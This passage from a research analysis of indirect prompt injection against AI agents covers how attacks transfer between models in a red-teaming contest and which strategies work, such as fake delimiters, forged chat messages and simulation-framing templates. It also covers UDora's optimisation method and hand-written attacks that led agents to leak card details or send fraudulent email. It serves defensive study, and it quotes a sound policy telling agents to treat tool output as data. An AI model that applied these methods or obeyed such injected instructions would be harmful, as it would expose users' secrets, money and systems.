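| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50%, on rerun | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (150 attacks) | At least 12% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 (454 attacks) | 1–5% | Above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (276 attacks) | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

The attacks from Opus 4.5 transferred far better than any of the optimized strings from Qwen3-4B. At least half of them worked again on Opus 4.5, so their retention was at most 88% on the least vulnerable target and at most 162% on the most vulnerable one. Different chat templates and function-calling formats did not prevent the attacks from transferring.

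The test had no baseline in which models received the same requests without persuasion. Qwen3 VL followed more than half of all the attacks, so it might have followed many of the plain requests too. The missing baseline matters less for the resistant models, because even most of the refined attacks failed on them.

### Why the direction matters

In the post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says that attacks transfer from robust models to less robust ones, "but not the other way around". That is slightly too strong, since some attacks from Sonnet 4.5 also worked on the more robust Opus 4.5. CAISI also helped with the paper's analysis, so its post isn't independent confirmation. But Ball and colleagues saw the same tendency with jailbreak suffixes, and Zhou and colleagues saw it with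 triggers for malicious tools.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Selection could produce much of the same pattern even if attacks differed only in strength. Suppose models vary in resistance, and an attack works whenever its strength exceeds the model's resistance. Nearly all attacks that work on Opus 4.5 will then also work on less resistant models, while most that work on Qwen3 VL will be too weak for Opus 4.5.

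Differences in the scenarios may also explain part of the asymmetry. The 44 attacks from Opus 4.5 come from at most 17 scenarios (the 13 main ones in which it failed and perhaps the four pilots). Most models are probably easy to attack in these scenarios. With no more than nine attacks per scenario, the 276 from Qwen3 VL must cover at least 31 scenarios, including many in which no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded. Comparing attacks from both sources within the same scenarios would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

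Participants also reused attacks, which the researchers acknowledge may inflate the transfer rates. The matrix records the model on which an attack succeeded, which may not be the model on which it was developed. A participant could refine an attack on a weak model and then succeed with it on several others, including Opus 4.5. If the copy from Opus 4.5 then "transfers" to the weak model, it only repeats the earlier success. This probably makes attacks from Opus 4.5 seem to transfer better than they would if participants had worked on that model alone.

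Chance also affects individual cells. The researchers ran each attack once per model, and many failed when rerun on their own source model. With 44 attacks, a measured rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The contrast with Qwen3 VL is too large to be explained by chance, but the exact order of the targets is less certain.

### An attacker with only a weaker open model

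Someone who can test only on a model like Qwen3 VL can still prepare attacks on other weak models, where 25–64% of the attacks that succeeded on Qwen3 VL also worked. Such testing helped very little against the Claude models. None of the attacks that succeeded on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 0.5% of direct attempts on it in the contest, although many of those direct attempts came from people who could adjust their text after each reply.

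This is difficult partly because success on a weak model is poor evidence that an attack is strong. Qwen3 VL followed 53% of the attacks in the whole set, so testing on it would discard only 47%. Even if every attack that works on Opus 4.5 also works on Qwen3 VL, only about 4.7% of the remaining attacks would work on Opus 4.5, up from 2.5% of the whole set. The attacker may well have written an attack that would work on Opus 4.5 but has no way to identify it.

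Readable wording didn't make the attacks transfer well to Sonnet 4.5. The human-written attacks from Qwen3 VL did about as badly there as the garbled strings that Hofer and colleagues built on the much smaller Qwen3-4B, though the two tests differ in other ways.

However, an attacker doesn't need an open model. The participants had no access to weights, and anyone who can pay for a closed model can also use its replies to refine attacks. This takes more work, since a success took about 200 attempts on Opus 4.5 and about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the provider may notice the attempts. The extra work may not be worthwhile for an attacker interested only in weak targets.

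Open models are also becoming harder to attack, at least with familiar injections. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces an open model from the AI company Reflection, tests AgentDojo's important-message attack in Reflection's own agent software. With no defence prompt, the attack succeeded 43.4% of the time on the open model Inkling 1T and 32.5% on gpt-oss-120b, but only 0.1% on GLM-5.3 and never on Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If the Arena's pattern holds, these last three could be much better source models than Qwen3 VL. But resistance to one well-known message is weak evidence of resistance to new ones, and Reflection didn't test whether attacks built on these models transfer.

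### Which kinds of wording transferred

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the attempts with 27 strategies, averaging four per attempt. In the contest itself, the choice of strategy made little difference, with success rates between 3.0% and 4.3% for 24 of the 27. The other three, which were redefining words, switching languages and emotional appeals, had success rates under 2%.

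In the transfer test, three strategies came out on top, each with a success rate of around 30%:

- writing out the desired tool call, including its arguments
- adding fake delimiters that seem to end the tool's output
- inserting fake messages from the user and the assistant.

Fake reasoning, which had the highest rate in the contest, transferred 27% of the time. The researchers suggest that this is because reasoning formats differ between models, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that forged reasoning works much better when it copies the target's style. But a gap of about three points is small, especially since a typical attack belongs to several categories.

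The success of written-out calls suggests that models often translate them into their own function-calling format. It doesn't show that the same text would work on an agent with different tools, because every model in a scenario had the same tools.

The site gave each participant random pseudonyms for the models, so nobody could look up a target's chat template and copy it. Fake delimiters and messages still transferred comparatively well, which suggests that approximate markers can work. Unlike ChatInject's controlled tests, the Arena can't separate the effect of the markers from the effect of the words between them.

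The best strategies also depended on the model and the task. The GPT and Claude families were relatively susceptible to fake delimiters, while other strategies worked better on open models. Only one strategy, attaching a harmful shell command to a harmless one, was in the top three for more than one kind of agent.

### One template in 21 scenarios

The researchers also looked for nearly identical attacks that worked in different scenarios. They converted each successful attack into a vector and linked any two whose cosine similarity was above 0.8. Five of the resulting connected groups covered at least three scenarios.

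The largest group contains 63 attacks, which together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In these attacks, the attacker tells the agent that it is inside a simulation and presents the injected text as the simulation's controls. The group with the next widest reach succeeded in eight scenarios and on five models. Its attacks resemble formal documents that replace the agent's usual guidelines.

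These counts show how far a template can spread, but they aren't success rates. Twenty-one scenarios and nine models make 189 combinations, so 63 attacks can cover at most a third of them. The groups also exclude failed attempts, and the template needed small changes between scenarios.

One participant wrote all 63 attacks. Each of the next three groups also came from one person, so the evidence for broadly useful templates comes largely from a few people who kept adapting an idea that worked. The exception is a group of 19 attacks by nine people, which start with harmless content, such as a job application, before giving a malicious command. These attacks worked on nine models but in only three scenarios. The nine participants may have reached the idea independently or picked it up from existing techniques.

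### The 95 public attacks

Gray Swan published the contest's software but kept most of the attacks private. The public set contains 95 attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL and failed on every closed model in the transfer test. Researchers can use them to study why attacks fail to transfer, or to test defences for Qwen3 VL.

The 95 attacks can't be used to estimate how often attacks transfer from Qwen3 VL to closed models, because they were selected for failing on the closed models already tested. They would probably do badly on similar new models too, so a developer who tested a closed model only on this set could easily conclude that it was safer than it is. The 95 are about a third of the 276 attacks from Qwen3 VL, but the other two thirds don't provide a transfer rate either, because it isn't clear whether the 95 include every attack that met the selection condition.

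### Later rounds and newer models

Gray Swan has since held the Arena several more times. Reflection lists a round in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August, as well as a separate bounty for attacks on production agents.

The early 2026 round supplied the attacks for a new benchmark. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, it contains 1,130 attacks, chosen for their broad applicability, in 28 scenarios. This selection should make transfer look more common than it is for a typical successful attack, which is the opposite of the selection effect in the 95 public attacks.

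Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the company's report on the model's testing, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30.4% |
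| GPT-5.6-Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro but warns that the result isn't comparable, because participants had attacked that model in the contest. This implies that the other models had not been targets, so their results would measure transfer.

A single attempt on GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, nearly twice the rate reported for 15 attempts. The successes must therefore be concentrated in some scenarios, so extra attempts help most where the model is vulnerable.

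Claude's developer reported its low rates and also helped to create the benchmark. After the first Arena, Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its models and on the open models, to help make the company's models more robust. If the companies trained on these attacks, their newer models may be especially resistant to the kinds of attack that Arena participants favour.

In Anthropic's own results, resistance to transferred attacks evidently didn't guarantee resistance to other attacks in a different setting. Mythos 5 did almost as well as Opus 5 against the transferred attacks in the Arena benchmark. But in a browser test with attacks by professional red-teamers and without the product's safeguards, 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5 succeeded, compared with 3.7% on Opus 5.

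Reasoning complicates comparisons between rounds. Most models in the first Arena had reasoning switched off, while Anthropic's benchmark results are for models with it switched on. Kimi K2 was more resistant with reasoning, but the effect isn't consistent. On Opus 4.8, reasoning lowered the attack success rate from 17.4% to 7.0% in a coding test but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test.

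The coding test used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns partly from human techniques. Gray Swan tuned Shade on earlier models and then ran it against newer ones in the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. As with RL-Hammer, this tested transfer of the attacker rather than of fixed strings. On Opus 5 with reasoning, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one worked in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

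Reflection commissioned a similar test of its Beam model from Gray Swan, using 85 recorded agent tasks and a version of the Shade attacker that had trained against Claude models. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but the search found a working injection in most scenarios. Reflection advises caution in comparing models on this test because of Shade's training. In the Arena, attacks refined on Claude models transferred best.

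## Commercial agents and the frameworks around the model

The Arena ran different models inside the same software. Commercial agents also differ in their frameworks, and an attacker usually can't see how a product's framework processes the text it fetches. That processing is more likely to break an optimized string, which depends on exact tokens, than a request in plain English. Most attacks that researchers have demonstrated on commercial agents are in plain English, so they didn't depend on the framework preserving exact tokens.

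### From the web page to the model

Suppose a shopping agent opens a web page where an attacker has planted an injection. The framework first extracts the text, and it may remove HTML tags, collapse repeated spaces, replace unusual characters or discard passages that a visitor can't see. A plain request survives these small changes, but an optimized string may not, because one changed character can alter how the tokenizer splits the text around it. Replacing random tokens damaged the garbled prompts of Melamed and colleagues more than ordinary ones. An agent that works from screenshots doesn't receive the page as text tokens, so it may lose the exact string while still reading the plain request.

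Frameworks also truncate long tool outputs. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection ran its injection tests in Mirror, its own agent framework, which limited each tool output to 2,000 characters. An injection beyond the limit never reaches the model. Long injections are the most likely to be cut, and these are often the readable ones, such as ChatInject's seven-turn dialogues. The optimized strings that Hofer and colleagues built add only 30 tokens to a short request. But if one is cut partway through, the model receives a fragment that was not tested during the search, while half of a plain request may still make sense.

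Some frameworks have a second model summarize a page before the main model reads it. An attack that depends on an exact string won't reach the main model intact unless the summarizer copies that string. The meaning of a plainly worded request can survive, but a summary such as "the page asks visitors for their order number" is weaker than the original instruction. The summarizer may also follow the injection itself, so a plainly worded attack could succeed against either model.

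Adding delimiters around tool output, or a warning beside it, changes the context in which a search optimized an injected string. A plain request stays just as readable, but formatting can still affect whether it works. In tests by Edelman and colleagues, forged messages failed on Claude Opus 5 with one format for tool results and worked with another.

A framework can also screen the text for injections. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announces products that do this for AI gateways, the software through which some companies route their requests to models. Garbled text should be easier to flag than fluent English, because any language model assigns it a low probability. A planted bill that looks like other bills gives the screen much less evidence of an injection.

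### Checks on the action

Some protections apply to the agent's action rather than the injected text. If the framework asks the user to approve a payment, an injection triggers the same approval request whether it is an optimized string or plain language. Plain language has one advantage here because it can give the model a believable reason for the payment to pass on to the user.

Many coding agents have an automatic mode that runs a command without asking the user if a classifier judges it to be safe. If the classifier also reads the injected text, an optimized string has to work on both the classifier and the agent's model. An injection that gives a plausible explanation might work on both.

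In a stricter framework, the model chooses its tool calls from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside data, and the framework refuses any call that wasn't planned. This stops both kinds of injection from adding a call. An attacker can still corrupt the data that goes into a planned call, such as the account number on a bill, but that requires a believable false value rather than an instruction. Fixing the plan in advance also makes the agent less flexible, because it can't plan for a request such as "do what my manager's email asks" before reading the email.

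### The same model in different frameworks

A limited search in late 2026 found no study that ran the same injections on one model in several complete frameworks, so only a rough comparison across separate studies is possible. AgentDojo's important-message attack succeeded against gpt-oss-120b 32.5% of the time in Mirror and 26.5% of the time in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*. The model also completed more ordinary tasks in Mirror, 75.3% compared with 61.9%. In both studies, the attack's success rate was about 43% of the completion rate for ordinary tasks, so the difference may come from how well each set-up let the model use its tools.

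The frameworks may matter more on AgentDyn. In *Climbing the Hill*, a fixed hand-written attack never succeeded on DeepSeek V4 Flash. In Mirror, the benchmark's default attack succeeded on the same model in 10.0% of 560 cases. The two attacks may be the same message, but any difference in model settings between the studies could also explain the gap. Reflection warns that scores from Mirror aren't directly comparable to public results.

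Reflection also ran a more controlled test, in which it kept the models and the injections the same and added a short policy to Mirror's prompt. The policy tells the agent that tool outputs are data, that only the user's request is a trusted source of intent, and that it should ignore any instructions it finds in tool results. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | AgentDojo tasks, no policy | AgentDojo tasks, policy | AgentDyn tasks, no policy | AgentDyn tasks, policy |
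|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

On AgentDojo tasks, the attack on Inkling retained less than 3% of its effect, and the attack on gpt-oss-120b retained 16%. The injection is in plain English, so differences between frameworks can block readable text too. However, Reflection tested only one fixed message, and an attacker who knew about the policy could rewrite it. Chang and colleagues found that similar warnings did little against forged chat templates.

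The evidence for coding agents comes from demonstrations without success rates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* describes one that the AI Now Institute published in July 2026. Plain-language instructions hidden in a software project led Anthropic's Claude Code to run harmful code with three Claude models, and OpenAI's Codex to do so with GPT-5.5. The attack therefore worked across both models and frameworks. Both tools were in a mode that skips user approval for commands that seem safe.

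A framework can also give planted text more authority. Codex treats project files named AGENTS.md as trusted instructions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows that a malicious software library could write such a file and steer the agent. The text needs no forged role markers, because the framework presents it as guidance from the project. OpenAI concluded that the attack adds little to the existing risk, because an attacker must already be able to run code in the project.

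### UDora and the agent's own reasoning

An agent that reasons before acting may never write the fixed opening that most optimized strings aim for. Zhang, Yang and Li (2025), in *UDora*, therefore built each string around the reasoning that the agent actually produces. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Run the agent with the current string, and record its reasoning and the probability of each token.
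2. Find the places in the reasoning where the name of the attacker's tool would fit best, and insert it there.
3. Change tokens in the string to make the tool's name more probable at those places.

To rank the places without running the model on each one, UDora gives position j a score:

```
r_j  =  ( m + q ) / ( length of the tool's name in tokens + 1 )
```

Here m is the number of tokens at the start of the tool's name that already match the reasoning at that position, and q is the average probability of those tokens and the next one. If the first two tokens of a four-token name match and q is 0.6, the score is 2.6 / 5, or 0.52. The search can insert the name at several places at once or add the places one at a time.

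Zhang and colleagues tested UDora on 100 InjecAgent cases in which the plain instruction had failed. They also tested it on 60 cases from WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the attack string is placed in a product's title and has to make the agent select an unsuitable product.

| Model and test | Emphatic order | GCG | UDora, better mode | UDora, any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, InjecAgent | 57% | 77% | 93% | 99% |
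| Ministral 8B, InjecAgent | 2% | 50% | 72% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WebShop | 8.5% | 15.0% | 56.8% | 61.8% |
| Ministral 8B, WebShop | 28.3% | 51.8% | 81.8% | 91.5% |

The last column counts a case as a success if any of eight settings worked, so it gives UDora more attempts than GCG. On InjecAgent, the agent only had to choose the attacker's tool, whatever arguments it passed. Each string ran on the same model used to find it, so the table doesn't measure transfer.

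A string fitted to one model's reasoning could transfer badly, since another model may reason in a different order or not at all. In a separate test on harmful user requests, Ministral tended to write its tool call immediately, and GCG, which targets a fixed opening, succeeded 99.4% of the time, about as well as UDora. Ye and colleagues' work on forged reasoning also suggests that matching the model's reasoning style matters.

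### One example on Perplexity

Zhang and colleagues then tested Sonar, Perplexity's web search agent, with strings optimized on Llama 3.1. They report that the strings "can easily be adapted" to Sonar, but they document only one success and don't give the number of attempts, the success rate or a baseline without the string.

The trial's strings were also closer to text-targeted suffixes than to action-targeted injections. They accompanied harmful requests from the user, such as a question about money laundering, and had to make the agent search for an answer. Like the LeChat and ChatGLM strings, they were in the user's turn rather than in data the agent had fetched.

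A second trial, which did use planted data, targeted an email agent built with Microsoft's AutoGen framework and running on GPT-4o. The attacker sent an email asking for the user's recent messages, with an optimized string attached. The agent sent the messages, although its prompt told it not to reveal private information. In an example without the string, it refused.

However, Zhang and colleagues optimized this string on GPT-4o itself, so it didn't have to transfer. They had no access to the weights but could see the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position. They replaced tokens at random and kept each change that raised UDora's score. The paper again reports a success but no success rate. Still, it shows that an attacker can sometimes optimize directly against a closed model, as long as the provider reveals token probabilities.

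### Hand-written attacks on commercial agents

In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) doubted that transfer was practical. They argued that transferred attacks work best when the source and target behave similarly, and that an agent's many unknown components might limit transfer. They didn't test this argument, but wrote attacks by hand against agents whose workings they didn't know.

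The researchers mainly targeted Computer Use, Anthropic's agent for operating a computer. The attacker writes a Reddit post that links to their own website, which contains further instructions. In one of the attacks, the researchers used an invented product so that real shoppers wouldn't find the posts.

| Target and attack | Successes |
|---|---|
| Computer Use reveals card details, starting from a Reddit post | 10 of 10 |
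| Computer Use reveals card details, given the link directly | 0 of 10 |
| Computer Use downloads and runs an untrusted file, starting from a Reddit post | 10 of 10 |
| Computer Use sends a fraudulent email to the user's contact | 10 of 10 |
| PaperQA, a research agent, retrieves a planted document | 100 of 100 |

Li and colleagues could not measure success rates on a second web agent, MultiOn, because the company behind it had taken it offline. They report only that their earlier attacks on it worked. The PaperQA result measures retrieval from a collection of more than 10,000 documents, not a tool call.

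Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 74%. The trials also started when the agent reached the attacker's post, so the rates don't include the chance that it would find the post. Still, the attacker needed neither an optimized string nor knowledge of the chat template. The simplest posts, with no images and little justification, worked best.

The ten failures show that the agent's route to the linked site matters a lot. Li and colleagues conclude that the agent trusted Reddit and extended that trust to the site. But giving the agent the link directly also removed the post's instruction, so Reddit's reputation may not explain the whole difference.

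These results are from early 2025 and probably overstate the risk from the same attacks on newer models. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge to extract secrets by email from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw agent framework. None of the about 6,000 attempts succeeded. The assistant's prompt prohibited several actions based on email content, including revealing credentials, so the result reflects both the model and these rules.

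### The bounty on production agents

The Gray Swan bounty mentioned in the *Beam Model Technical Report* covers indirect injections against production agent frameworks and may be a better test of current products. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection sponsored $300,000 in prizes and that new scenarios would appear weekly until November 2. Participants attack models in simulated environments with the models' safeguards on.

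On November 3, Gray Swan's news page listed the launch but no results. Reflection gives no results for Beam either. Success rates alone wouldn't show how well injections transfer between frameworks. To measure that, Gray Swan would have to rerun the successful attacks in other frameworks with the same model, much as it reran the first Arena's attacks on other models.

### Whether attackers need transfer

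Differences between agents do the most to stop an attacker who doesn't know the target's model, framework or tools. Many products also hide token probabilities, which rules out the method that worked on the AutoGen agent.

An attacker can often buy access to the same agent the victim uses and refine injections by testing them on it, much as the Arena's participants did with closed models. Coding agents are especially easy to study because the attacker can install the same software as the victim.

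*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, tested coding agents from three vendors in their default configurations. He repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from Anthropic's agent and learned from each fix where to look next. He considered the injections only a delivery mechanism and the real weakness to be how the frameworks determined what to trust. One attack could therefore threaten many users who had kept the default settings.

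Plain language further reduces the need for exact matching, as Li and colleagues and the AI Now Institute showed, but attackers still need skill. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical expertise than fooling chatbots did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The OpenClaw challenge also shows that attacks in plain language can fail even after many attempts. Attackers could write to the assistant in ordinary English, so its defences didn't depend on an unfamiliar format.

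Transfer still matters when the target is a company's internal agent that outsiders can't query. The attacker may be able to buy the same model and install the same framework, but still wouldn't know the system prompt, the company's own tools or its data. These unknowns hinder injections written as plain requests, but they are a bigger obstacle for injections that depend on an exact string.

### A low success rate over many encounters

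An attack that rarely works can still be dangerous if agents encounter it often. With n independent encounters and a success rate of p in each, the chance of at least one success is

```
1 − (1 − p)^n        for p = 0.01 and n = 300:   1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95
```

So at 1% per encounter, 300 encounters give about a 95% chance of at least one success, with three successes expected on average.

Public contests have produced average attack success rates above 1%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports more than 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts (about 3%) in a 2025 contest with 22 models. Zou describes this as roughly one violation in every 25 chats. These averages combine skilled and unskilled attackers, easy and hard tasks, and weak and strong models, so they can't serve as p for a particular agent. A rate of 1% is implausible for the OpenClaw assistant, because 6,000 independent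 attempts would then have produced about 60 leaks.

Independence is also a poor assumption when a single string is reused. If the string fails on one model in one framework, trying it there again mostly repeats the same test, because the tokens, the template and the extraction rules stay the same. The results still differ somewhat because the model's answers vary randomly.

The table shows how much this can matter for one agent that encounters the same string 300 times. Each row has an average success rate of 1% and three expected successes.

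| How the 1% arises | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| The string has a 1% chance at every encounter on every kind of agent | 95% |
| It has a 10% chance per encounter on one kind of agent in ten, and never works on the others | 10% |
| It always works on one kind of agent in a hundred, and never on the others | 1% |

The risk to a given user is therefore much lower in the last case than the simple formula suggests. But if 300 customers use the same product, there is a 1% chance that the string works on all of them. Shared models and frameworks make it more likely that many customers are harmed at once, even though the average harm stays the same.

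Benchmarks that use different attacks better reflect repeated exposure to varied attempts. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from a Gray Swan tracker that tries 15 attacks on each model. The chance of compromise was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If 300 encounters amounted to 20 independent sets of 15, Argon's chance of at least one compromise would be about 37%. Real sets would overlap in their methods, so the true figure is probably lower.

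A reused string is also easy to block, because once a company has identified it, a simple text match can stop it for every customer. An attacker who rewrites a plain request for each target avoids that filter, and varying the wording and approach makes the encounters more independent. The 95% calculation therefore fits a varied campaign better than one string copied across the web.
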